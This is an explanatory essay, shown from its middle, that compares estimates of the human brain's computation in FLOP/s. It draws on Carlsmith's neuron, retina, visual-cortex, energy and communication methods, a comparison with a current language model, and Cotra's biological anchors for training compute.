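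The ELM neuron needed about 53,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, to reach an AUC of 0.991, which Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed as good enough. Branch-ELM, a version that first adds up the inputs along each stretch of dendrite, needed only 8,104. An LSTM, a standard machine-learning network with memory, needed 266,000, so a good part of the reduction came from using a network with memory.

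These parameter counts translate roughly into FLOP/s, because each network uses each parameter about once per simulated millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition.

| Imitation of the same simulated neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
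| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,104 | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The better designs reduce the total by three orders of magnitude. It falls further if the model doesn't treat every cell as a large pyramidal neuron. The cortex has only about 16 billion neurons, and most of the brain's other neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with comparatively few synapses. If simpler models were used outside the cortex, Branch-ELM would be needed only for the cortical neurons, which would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, only slightly above Carlsmith's range.

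The ELM results also contain some evidence for complexity. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions required between 10 and 20 memory units, many more than traditional models have, and that performance dropped sharply without the hidden layer. They also trained a leaky integrate-and-fire model, a traditional point neuron whose voltage fades over time. Its AUC was only 0.912, which means it ranked about one pair of milliseconds in 11 wrongly, compared with about one in 110 for the seven-layer network. This comparison may be a little unfair to the simple model, which perhaps never reached its firing threshold after training. Branch-ELM also used information about which inputs lie next to each other on the dendrite, and it did worse without it.

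All these figures measure how hard it is to copy one cell's behaviour with a particular kind of network, to a precision the researchers chose. The computation needed depends heavily on the method. By Carlsmith's very loose estimate, running the original detailed simulation for every neuron would take about 10²⁴ FLOP/s, a million times as much as running Branch-ELM. Neuroscientists use trained networks to save computing power when they simulate large circuits, as *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes. The time step also affects the size of the network. A network trained for *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* had 31 million parameters, mainly because it worked in steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1.

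Doing a neuron's part of the brain's work may take much less computation than copying the neuron. One neuron in the locust helps the animal jump away from approaching objects, and researchers think its dendrites and cell body compute logarithms, multiplication and addition. Copying all of the cell's electrical behaviour could take a large model, but a computer can do that arithmetic directly. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a neuron can do anything that the network imitating it can do. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane couldn't be used to run the supercomputer's other programs.

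Matching a real neuron could also take more computing power than these copies use, because they imitate a simulation and not a living cell. Shaul Druckmann, another of the experts Carlsmith consulted, does not think it obvious that such simulations capture everything a neuron does. Even so, the ELM results remove most of the reason to take an estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s for dendrites seriously. There is still a good case for the upper part of Carlsmith's range, or for one order of magnitude more.

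### Learning

The models above describe a neuron that never changes. In a real brain, experience alters the strength of synapses (synaptic plasticity), how readily neurons fire (intrinsic plasticity), and which cells connect to each other. Many tasks end before the slower changes can affect them. But the brain can also learn new tasks, so Carlsmith includes all these changes in his estimate.

Some structural changes in the brain are too rare to add much to the estimate. In adult mice, Zuo and colleagues (2005) found that 3% to 5% of dendritic spines disappeared and formed over two weeks. If 5% of 10¹⁵ human synapses changed in that time, there would be about 40 million changes per second. Even if each took a million FLOP to model, the total would be below 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. New neurons would add even less, since an adult human seems to grow hundreds a day at most.

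Other changes are fast. Short-term plasticity, which alters a synapse for hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, may contribute to working memory. Another type of plasticity depends on the timing of spikes to within a few milliseconds. Even slow changes may need frequent computation. A synapse might strengthen only once an hour, but in response to constantly shifting chemical levels that a model might have to track.

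Neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns, so Carlsmith considers how much computation several candidates would need. Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, calculates how changing each connection would affect the error and then adjusts them all. This requires an extra pass backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as running it forwards, so learning roughly doubles the total. Researchers disagree about whether the brain could do anything like gradient descent.

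More sophisticated learning methods also use how quickly the slope of the error changes, and the computation they need rises steeply with the size of the network. If the brain used one of these methods, the estimate would be far too low. But Christiano thinks this is extremely implausible, and Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue for it.

A model by Benna and Fusi (2016) is a better argument for a higher compute estimate, because it addresses a real problem. Synapses that change easily soon overwrite old memories, while synapses that resist change can't learn. Benna and Fusi give each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. When Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) added 30 such variables per synapse to artificial learning systems, the systems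 forgot less and took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

Carlsmith bases his budget for learning on these examples and on experts, who mostly suggested similar figures. He also considers Peter Lennie's estimate that more than half of the energy used in the cortex goes to ordinary signalling between neurons, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy, adding learning would less than double the total. This is only suggestive, since a chemical reaction that uses almost no energy can take a great deal of computation to simulate.

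The budget depends heavily on what a model has to update and how often. If it has to update every synapse every millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, a learning rule that takes 10 FLOP would need 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, one or two orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's range. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which are much more numerous than synapses, and that would raise the figure further.

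Learning is the least certain part of the estimate. For dendrites, researchers have a detailed simulated neuron that they can try to imitate with a smaller model. Nobody has an equivalent for learning, so the estimate of the computing power it needs is based on rules that might have little to do with the brain.

### Chemicals, electric fields and glia

Brain cells also communicate in ways other than ordinary spikes and synapses. Some of these clearly matter to what the brain can do, but Carlsmith asks whether they would add much to a computing estimate that already covers ordinary signalling and learning. He looks mainly at their speed, spatial precision and number. Other things being equal, a signal should take less computation to model if it is slow, rare, or spread over a whole group of cells. He doesn't claim that these tests are conclusive.

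Neuromodulators, chemicals that change the behaviour of groups of cells, seem to need little computation to model by all three tests. Many of them spread slowly through the space between cells. Neuropeptides, a class of larger signalling molecules, are also released rarely. Leng and Ludwig (2008) suggest that releasing a single packet takes several hundred spikes. A model could represent such a signal with one number that applies to many neurons at once.

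Gap junctions, which connect two cells directly and pass electrical signals between them in a fraction of a millisecond, are harder to dismiss. Because current can flow through them all the time, a model might have to update them every millisecond, a thousand times as often as a synapse that receives one spike per second. In that case, gap junction updates would dominate the total unless synapses outnumbered gap junctions by about a thousand to one. Gap junctions seem to be less common than synapses, but Carlsmith relies mostly on his impression that experts consider their role minor.

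Neurons also influence one another through the electric fields they create. In laboratory tissue, Chiang and colleagues (2019) saw a wave of activity pass between two pieces of hippocampus that they had physically separated. But the fields appear to change a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a rise of roughly 15 millivolts to fire, and the noise of a living brain may drown out the effect. Simulating the fields in detail would probably take a lot of computation, but an effect this small and imprecise may not need a detailed simulation.

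The other main candidates are astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the animal's actions are failing, then trigger a change in its behaviour. Carlsmith still expects glia to add little to the estimate. The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons, so if modelling a glial cell took as much computation on average as modelling a neuron, including glia would only about double the total. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell also uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

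Counting cells may be misleading here, because a single human astrocyte may influence about two million synapses. *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (Kozachkov et al., 2025) proposes a mathematical model in which the brain stores memories in the network of astrocyte branches as well as in the strengths of synapses. In this model, the number of memories per neuron grows as the network gets larger. The model is a theory, and it doesn't establish that real astrocytes store memories this way.

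If astrocytes do contribute to the brain's computation, modeling them could take a lot of compute even though they are slow. They can respond to nearby neurons in about 120 milliseconds, so a model might have to update their state at each synapse ten times a second. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ updates per second, which is more than the number of spikes through synapses, because the average neuron fires at most about once a second. At 10 FLOP per update, the higher figure would reach the top of Carlsmith's range, and at 100 it would exceed the range by an order of magnitude.

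### Reasons the estimate could be too high

Modelling each neuron separately may be wasteful. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. One explanation is that single neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many of them to represent the same thing. A digital computer doesn't have this problem. If it could track the ten variables instead of the neurons, it would model at least a hundred times fewer things. The saving in FLOP/s could be smaller, since the rules for how those variables change might be complicated. Laboratory animals also usually perform simple tasks, which may make their brain activity look simpler than it is. Carlsmith would have investigated this possible saving first if he had had more time.

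The precise timing of spikes may not matter much either. When Izhikevich and Edelman (2007) changed one spike in a large simulated network, the whole firing pattern changed within half a second. Real brains work despite constant random variation, so they probably don't depend on the exact pattern. In that case, a model doesn't have to predict every spike to the millisecond, which is what the seven-layer network was trained to do. Precise timing does matter in some systems, such as the owl's hearing, where neurons detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds.

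A comparison with computer chips suggests how large the error could be. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles per second. Somebody who didn't understand the chip might count 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Nobody knows whether counting spikes and synapses overestimates the brain's computation in a similar way, and it could also underestimate it by leaving out something essential.

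Evolution gives limited guidance on how much each neuron computes. Two experts argued that neurons first evolved for very simple jobs, and that evolution is more likely to recombine simple parts than to build complex computation into each cell. Erik De Schutter, who works on detailed models of neurons, replied that evolution works by adding complexity.

Leaving out parts of the brain wouldn't lower the estimate much. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but removing that many would reduce the estimate by less than an order of magnitude. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly have only mild intellectual impairments, though others are severely affected, and Carlsmith expects that some human tasks do need one.

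### Why neuroscience can't yet settle the matter

Researchers don't know what most circuits are for. They also can't give a neuron realistic input at thousands of synapses at once, which they would need to do to test whether a simplified model responds the same way. In slices of tissue, they can activate individual spines one after another, but slices lack most of the background activity of a living brain.

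A model that accurately predicts a neuron's spikes may still miss something important. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict the volume of a conversation, its common sounds and whose turn it is to speak, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, similarly argued that a model of vision might score well on average and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes.

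Jonas and Kording ran old video games on a simulated 6502 microprocessor and disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Each of these transistors performs a basic step that many programs could use, so none is specialised for a particular game. The same methods may work better on brains. But a modeller who doesn't understand how the chip processes information might well end up simulating its transistors, which is extremely wasteful. One such simulation of the 6502 used about a million clock cycles of a modern computer for each cycle of the original chip.

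Experts who start from simple models therefore still disagree widely with those who start from the cell's full complexity. Anthony Zador thinks that integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, are good enough. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, doubts that very simple models will be enough, and recommends planning for the worst case until someone shows which details can safely be omitted. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was a level of detail that would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, although attendees of such a workshop are not a representative sample.

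Carlsmith separates how to do neuroscience from how to bet on what it will eventually find. Researchers may have good reason to start with all the detail, since that could be the only way to discover what is unnecessary. Larson's rule also makes sense for an engineer who must be sure of having enough computing power. But a forecaster who always assumed the worst case would overestimate the computation needed, and so expect AI too late.

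The number of possible complications seems like a reason to expect a higher figure, because only one of them has to be real and require much more computation. Carlsmith argues that they are not independent, because if synapses perform complex computations that can't be simplified, dendrites probably do too. This makes it less likely that at least one of the complications is a serious problem. But if one is, several others probably are too, and the estimate could then be too low by many orders of magnitude. That is a reason to keep some probability on very high figures without moving the best guess very far.

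Beniaguev and colleagues proposed an experiment that could change the estimate. They suggested trying to teach a living cortical neuron a task that a deep network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. This should be possible if the neuron is comparable to such a network. Carlsmith says success would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models allow. Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

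## Estimates from the retina, energy use, communication and present AI models

The mechanistic estimate depends on which details of a cell matter, and neuroscientists don't know which do. Carlsmith's three other methods are meant to avoid this question. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, the limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information.

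### The retina

The retina, a thin layer of neural tissue in the eye, does the first stage of visual processing. It sends the results to the brain along the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibres, each from one ganglion cell. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than almost any other neural circuit, so it is a natural place to start.

Moravec treated each fibre as carrying information about one patch of the visual field. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion in each patch. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections per second, because people can't tell separate images apart much faster than that.

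**10⁶ fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second**

Moravec then multiplied by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's weight to the retina's, which gives his 1998 figure of 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The ratio depends on what is measured. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ, from Moravec's 0.02 grams to Sarpeshkar's 0.4. Sandberg preferred to count neurons, but Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting them understates the size of the rest of the brain. Carlsmith uses the full range of ratios, from 10³ to 10⁶, and gets 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

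The retina also does things that Moravec's estimate leaves out. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, adapts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

More recent estimates come from artificial neural networks that researchers trained to predict when ganglion cells fire. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained one on salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' real responses, not far below the 0.8 between the retina's own responses to repeats of the same stimulus. The network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to process one second of input. Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a different kind of network on primate cells, and Carlsmith estimates that it takes about 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell. For a million ganglion cells, he gets about 10¹³ FLOP/s from the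 salamander network and 10¹⁴ from the primate one. Multiplying by the same ratios as before gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The weakest step in this estimate is extrapolating from a few cells to a whole retina. Most of the salamander network's computation is in its first layer, which all the cells share, so adding more cells requires little extra computation. A typical experiment covers 5 to 15 cells, which gives about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith instead assumes that one network could serve 2,500 cells, which lowers the figure to about 10⁷. Using the experimental number of cells would have made his retina estimate 200 times higher. However, these networks may be far larger than necessary. An efficient image classifier processes larger, colour images using about half as many FLOP/s as the salamander network.

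Moravec's estimate for the retina therefore differs from the neural network estimates by four or five orders of magnitude, a gap at least as wide as Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the entire brain. This is partly because the estimates are for different tasks. Moravec asked how much computation it takes to find edges and motion, while the networks have to predict individual cells' activity. Moravec's question is more relevant to forecasting AI, but he answered it for only some of what the retina does.

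Scaling up from the retina also assumes that the rest of the brain works similarly. The retina probably changes less with experience, and signals mostly pass through it in one direction, whereas the cortex has many loops. Moravec argued that his figure could be too high, because vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina experts Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up.

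### The visual cortex

The visual cortex, which receives signals from the retina, can be compared with AI systems that do useful tasks. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and the right one is among its five best guesses about 95% of the time, close to the score of a person who tried the same test. It uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

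Some evidence suggests that such a classifier does part of what the visual cortex does. Both contain units that respond to curves and to edges at particular angles. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a classifier's internal features to predict the activity of cells in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. These predictions explained about 52% of the variance that a model could in principle explain.

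Carlsmith then needs to estimate what share of the brain's capacity goes to classifying images while a person is doing it, and how much more computation a classifier would need to do it as well as a person does. He calls his values for both "very made-up".

| Case | Share of the brain's capacity | Extra computation to match people | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% (a tenth of the visual cortex) | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
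| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% (a hundredth of the visual cortex) | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% (a hundredth of V1) | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle case, for example, the classifier needs 100 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹² FLOP/s to match people, and dividing by 0.1% gives 10¹⁵.

The share of the visual cortex that classifies pictures is the weakest number, because it may not mean anything. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Setting a very low minimum, such as a millionth, doesn't solve the problem, because the share may have no true value. The visual cortex doesn't seem to have a separate part for classifying pictures. In mice, the same V1 neurons that respond to images also carry signals about the animal's movements. In the monkey study, what the animal saw explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in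 only about half of the neurons.

The extra computation is hard to estimate too. Image classifiers do much worse when objects appear in unusual settings, and their scores fell by 40% to 45% on one test of this. A classifier that takes about 100 times as much computation does better, though still not as well as people. The middle case is based on this classifier, and Carlsmith says he pulled the further factor of ten in the high case "out of thin air". Choosing a different task would also change the result. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in one picture, takes 300 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2.

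Carlsmith still takes these estimates as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low. To get well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, he would have to assume that the classifier does only about a thousandth of the work of a model of just 1% of V1. That would be surprising if the classifier and the cortex process images in similar ways.

Similar calculations for other senses and skills give lower figures. In 2019, Eric Drexler compared a speech-recognition system that ran on 10⁹ FLOP/s with at least 0.1% of the brain, which implies at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. He compared a translation system that ran on 10¹¹ FLOP/s with 1% of the brain, which implies 10¹³. Kurzweil estimated 10¹⁴ from a program that locates sounds. Carlsmith did not check these estimates, and they depend on the same kind of guess about what share of the brain each task uses.

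### What the brain's energy could pay for

In any computer, erasing a bit of information releases some heat. Landauer's principle, which follows from basic thermodynamics, sets the minimum at *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

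**20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second**

An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and produces one, so it loses information unless the computer saves the inputs. If each FLOP erased one bit, a perfectly efficient computer could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the brain's energy supply. With 8-bit numbers, each FLOP erases at least 8 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Existing designs for digital multipliers also erase bits during the calculation, about 500 for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

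This would be a firm upper limit on brain FLOP/s if the brain worked by performing ordinary FLOPs, but it may not. A computer can avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. For example, if it adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum, it can recover the other. In theory, a machine built this way could do extremely complicated computations while erasing almost nothing. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* describes a hypothetical case in which proteins directly carry out the large matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. Landauer's principle would require those multiplications to be reversible, but Christiano points out that reversible ones are just as useful for deep learning, so the principle alone can't rule out this possibility.

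The better argument is that the brain doesn't look like a machine that avoids wasting energy. A reversible computer would need extremely precise parts, while the brain is warm and noisy and relies on chemicals that drift from place to place. One spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times *kT*, and even a single molecule of ATP releases about 25 *kT*. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second. Christiano would be extremely surprised if the brain got more useful computation out of one ATP molecule than engineers get out of one FLOP. If he is right, 10²⁰ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. He would also bet that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to match one FLOP, which lowers the estimate to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

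Efficient computation could still be happening somewhere researchers haven't looked. Cells use only about ten times the Landauer minimum when they build proteins from genetic instructions, according to a 2017 study that Carlsmith cites. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought it possible that nearly reversible processes play some part in the brain's computation. Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, mainly because several experts were confident of this and the other methods mostly give lower figures.

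In *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued instead that the brain is already close to the physical limits for a computer that runs on so little power. He put those limits well above Landauer's minimum because he thought that a reliable operation takes far more energy than that, and that moving bits along wires takes most of the rest. Critics on the forum replied that his figure for wires describes certain kinds of wire, not a physical limit, so a better design could do much more with the same energy.

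This dispute matters for how much computers could improve, but it has little effect on estimates of brain FLOP/s. On either view, the brain performs far fewer operations than the 7 × 10²¹ per second that the Landauer limit allows on 20 watts, because either each operation needs much more energy than the Landauer minimum, as Cannell argues, or the brain wastes much of its energy, as his critics argue. At 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, the brain has about 70 million times the Landauer minimum available for each one.

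So energy use is a reason to doubt the highest estimates, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP/s it might take to simulate every neuron in detail. It can't help us choose between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because even the strictest of these energy limits is a hundred times the higher figure.

### Moving information around

Christiano suggested that the brain's communication may be easier to measure than its computation. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, each spike could arrive at any of 1,000 moments and so carries about 10 bits (2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000). Timing to the nearest microsecond would only double this to 20 bits. He estimated from the number and length of the brain's fibres that the brain sends at most about 10⁹ bytes per second over long distances and 10¹¹ over short ones.

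A V100 chip moves about 10¹² bytes per second to and from its own memory, which is 10 times the brain's short-distance figure, and 3 × 10¹¹ to and from other chips, which is 300 times the brain's long-distance figure. Christiano argues that if all we know about two computers is that they are similar in one respect, the best guess is that they are similar in others. On that basis, the brain's computing power would be no more than a V100's, or about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

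This kind of argument can give answers more than five orders of magnitude apart, depending on which resource the forecaster compares between brains and computers. Carlsmith notes that it would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to store one byte for each of the brain's synapses. If the brain's computing power matched that of all those chips, it would be between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But the brain's 20 watts would run only a fifteenth of a V100, so a comparison based on electricity would imply about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Christiano also acknowledged that the balance between communication and computation in computers has changed over time, and that using the balance in older processors would give very low estimates for the brain.

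AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses a standard measure of communication in supercomputers, traversed edges per second (TEPS). TEPS measures how fast a computer can search through a network of points by following the links between them. If neurons are the points, synapses are the links, and each spike through a synapse counts as following one link, the brain runs at between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers perform about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

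This isn't really independent support for the upper half of the mechanistic range, because both methods start from the count of spikes through synapses. AI Impacts in effect allows 500 to 600 FLOP for each of these spikes, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100, and it uses the higher number only because some supercomputers were built with that ratio of computation to communication.

According to ZME Science, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech reviewed a century of experiments on activities such as typing and playing video games, and concluded that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second. The senses take in vastly more. But the figure measures people's output, which is little guide to how much computation produced it. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves conveys 5 bits, whether they guessed or thought for an hour.

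### A language model as a comparison

When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, image classifiers were the obvious AI systems to compare with the brain. Language models now do a much wider range of tasks, so the functional method can start from one of them instead. The calculation below is simple arithmetic, not a published estimate.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. Mistral Large 4, a current model in October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters. A person reads roughly five tokens per second.

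**2 FLOP × 49 billion parameters × 5 tokens per second ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s**

That is about 2,000 times less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, and 20 times less than the bottom of his range. The mechanistic estimate would be far too high if the model could do everything a person can, but there are several reasons not to conclude that it is.

Most importantly, the model doesn't do everything a person can. It doesn't control a body, and its parameters stay fixed while it works, whereas the brain goes on learning. So the forecaster again has to guess what share of the brain the model replaces. If it does the work of a tenth of the brain but would need 10 times the computation to do it equally well, the whole brain comes to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If it does the work of a thousandth and would need 1,000 times the computation, the total is 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. These guesses cover about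 the same range as Carlsmith's for the visual cortex, and the evidence for them is no better.

Writing may also be a task that the brain does inefficiently. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it with one FLOP. He thinks recognising objects is a fairer test, because evolution shaped the brain to do it. Language is probably somewhere in between, because people have had speech for a long time but did not evolve to write software.

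Models that reason at length before answering use more computation than the reading-speed figure suggests, though usually not enough to close the gap. Each token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. If a model writes 100,000 tokens to solve a problem that takes a person an hour, it uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 3 × 10¹² FLOP for each second of the person's time. To use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would have to produce about 10,000 tokens for every second the person works, or 36 million in the hour. A system that runs many copies of a model at once could reach that.

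The figure of 2 FLOP per parameter also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a standard design with 60 layers and a width of 8,000 numbers, attention takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token at 100,000 tokens of text, which would triple the total. At a million tokens, the total would be about 20 times as high. Many models use forms of attention that need less computation, so for most purposes the correction is well under a factor of ten.

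For memory, *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest current networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, compared with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in the brain. If a parameter corresponds roughly to a synapse, today's largest models are 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the brain, which is about enough to explain their lower FLOP/s. The comparison would then give no reason to lower the estimate for the brain. But nobody knows whether a parameter does as much as a synapse, or more.

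The comparison does show that a system running on far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can do a good deal of the work people do with language, so forecasters shouldn't treat brain FLOP/s as a threshold AI must reach to be useful.

### How the estimates compare

Since 2020, authors who need a figure for the brain's computing power have mostly taken one from earlier work. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation by AI might affect the economy, starts from the same figure but raises it by one to two orders of magnitude for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says the question has "no canonical answer". Agreement among these works is therefore weak evidence that Carlsmith was right.

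*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a new, higher estimate of 9 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The lower part of that range comes from multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest a neuron could fire. Real neurons average about one spike per second or fewer, and at that rate the same calculation would give less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

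The estimates in the table below cluster loosely around Carlsmith's range, but this supports the range less than it seems to, because several of them use the same counts of neurons and synapses, and the functional estimates depend on guesses that could easily have been different. The methods that avoid modelling neurons give no strong reason to change the best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and they don't narrow the range around it.

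| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling neurons and synapses (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Which details of a cell matter |
| Networks that copy one detailed neuron, scaled up | 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ | Copying a cell may take more than doing its job |
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | Leaves out much of what the retina does |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | From a few cells to a whole retina |
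| Visual cortex, low case | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | Share of the brain that classifies images |
| Visual cortex, middle case | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | The same |
| Visual cortex, high case | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | The same |
| Speech, translation and sound location (Drexler, Kurzweil) | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | Share of the brain that does each task |
| Landauer's principle | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | The brain may not work by ordinary FLOPs |
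| ATP supply | At most 10²⁰ | Assumes no more than one FLOP's worth of work per molecule |
| Communication compared with a V100 | At most 10¹⁴ | Ignores memory and power |
| Traversed edges per second (AI Impacts) | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Assumes the brain is balanced like a supercomputer |
| Neurons firing at top speed (*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*) | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁸ | Real neurons fire far less often |
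| Language model at reading speed, adjusted for share and quality | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁷ | Both adjustments are guesses |

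## From running a brain-sized model to training one

Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is only for running a finished system. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) sets out six hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). Each is based on a biological anchor, adjusted for how good machine learning was in 2020. The resulting estimates are for 2020 algorithms only, and Cotra accounts for later improvements separately.

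| Hypothesis | Basis for the training compute | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized network with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
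| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

The five hypotheses that start from the human brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s give estimates that span ten orders of magnitude, and the evolution hypothesis widens that range by another three. Each weight is Cotra's probability that a hypothesis is roughly right about the minimum training compute needed.

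### The size of the model

The three neural-network hypotheses together have 65% of the weight. They assume that developers take the kind of network that existed in 2020, make it big enough that running it takes about as much computation as the brain uses, and train it until it can do transformative work.

Cotra estimates that running the model takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, which for text is about three or four words. The research group Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report quotes her example of a model that runs on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads 1,000 times as fast, so it uses no more computation per subjective second than a person.

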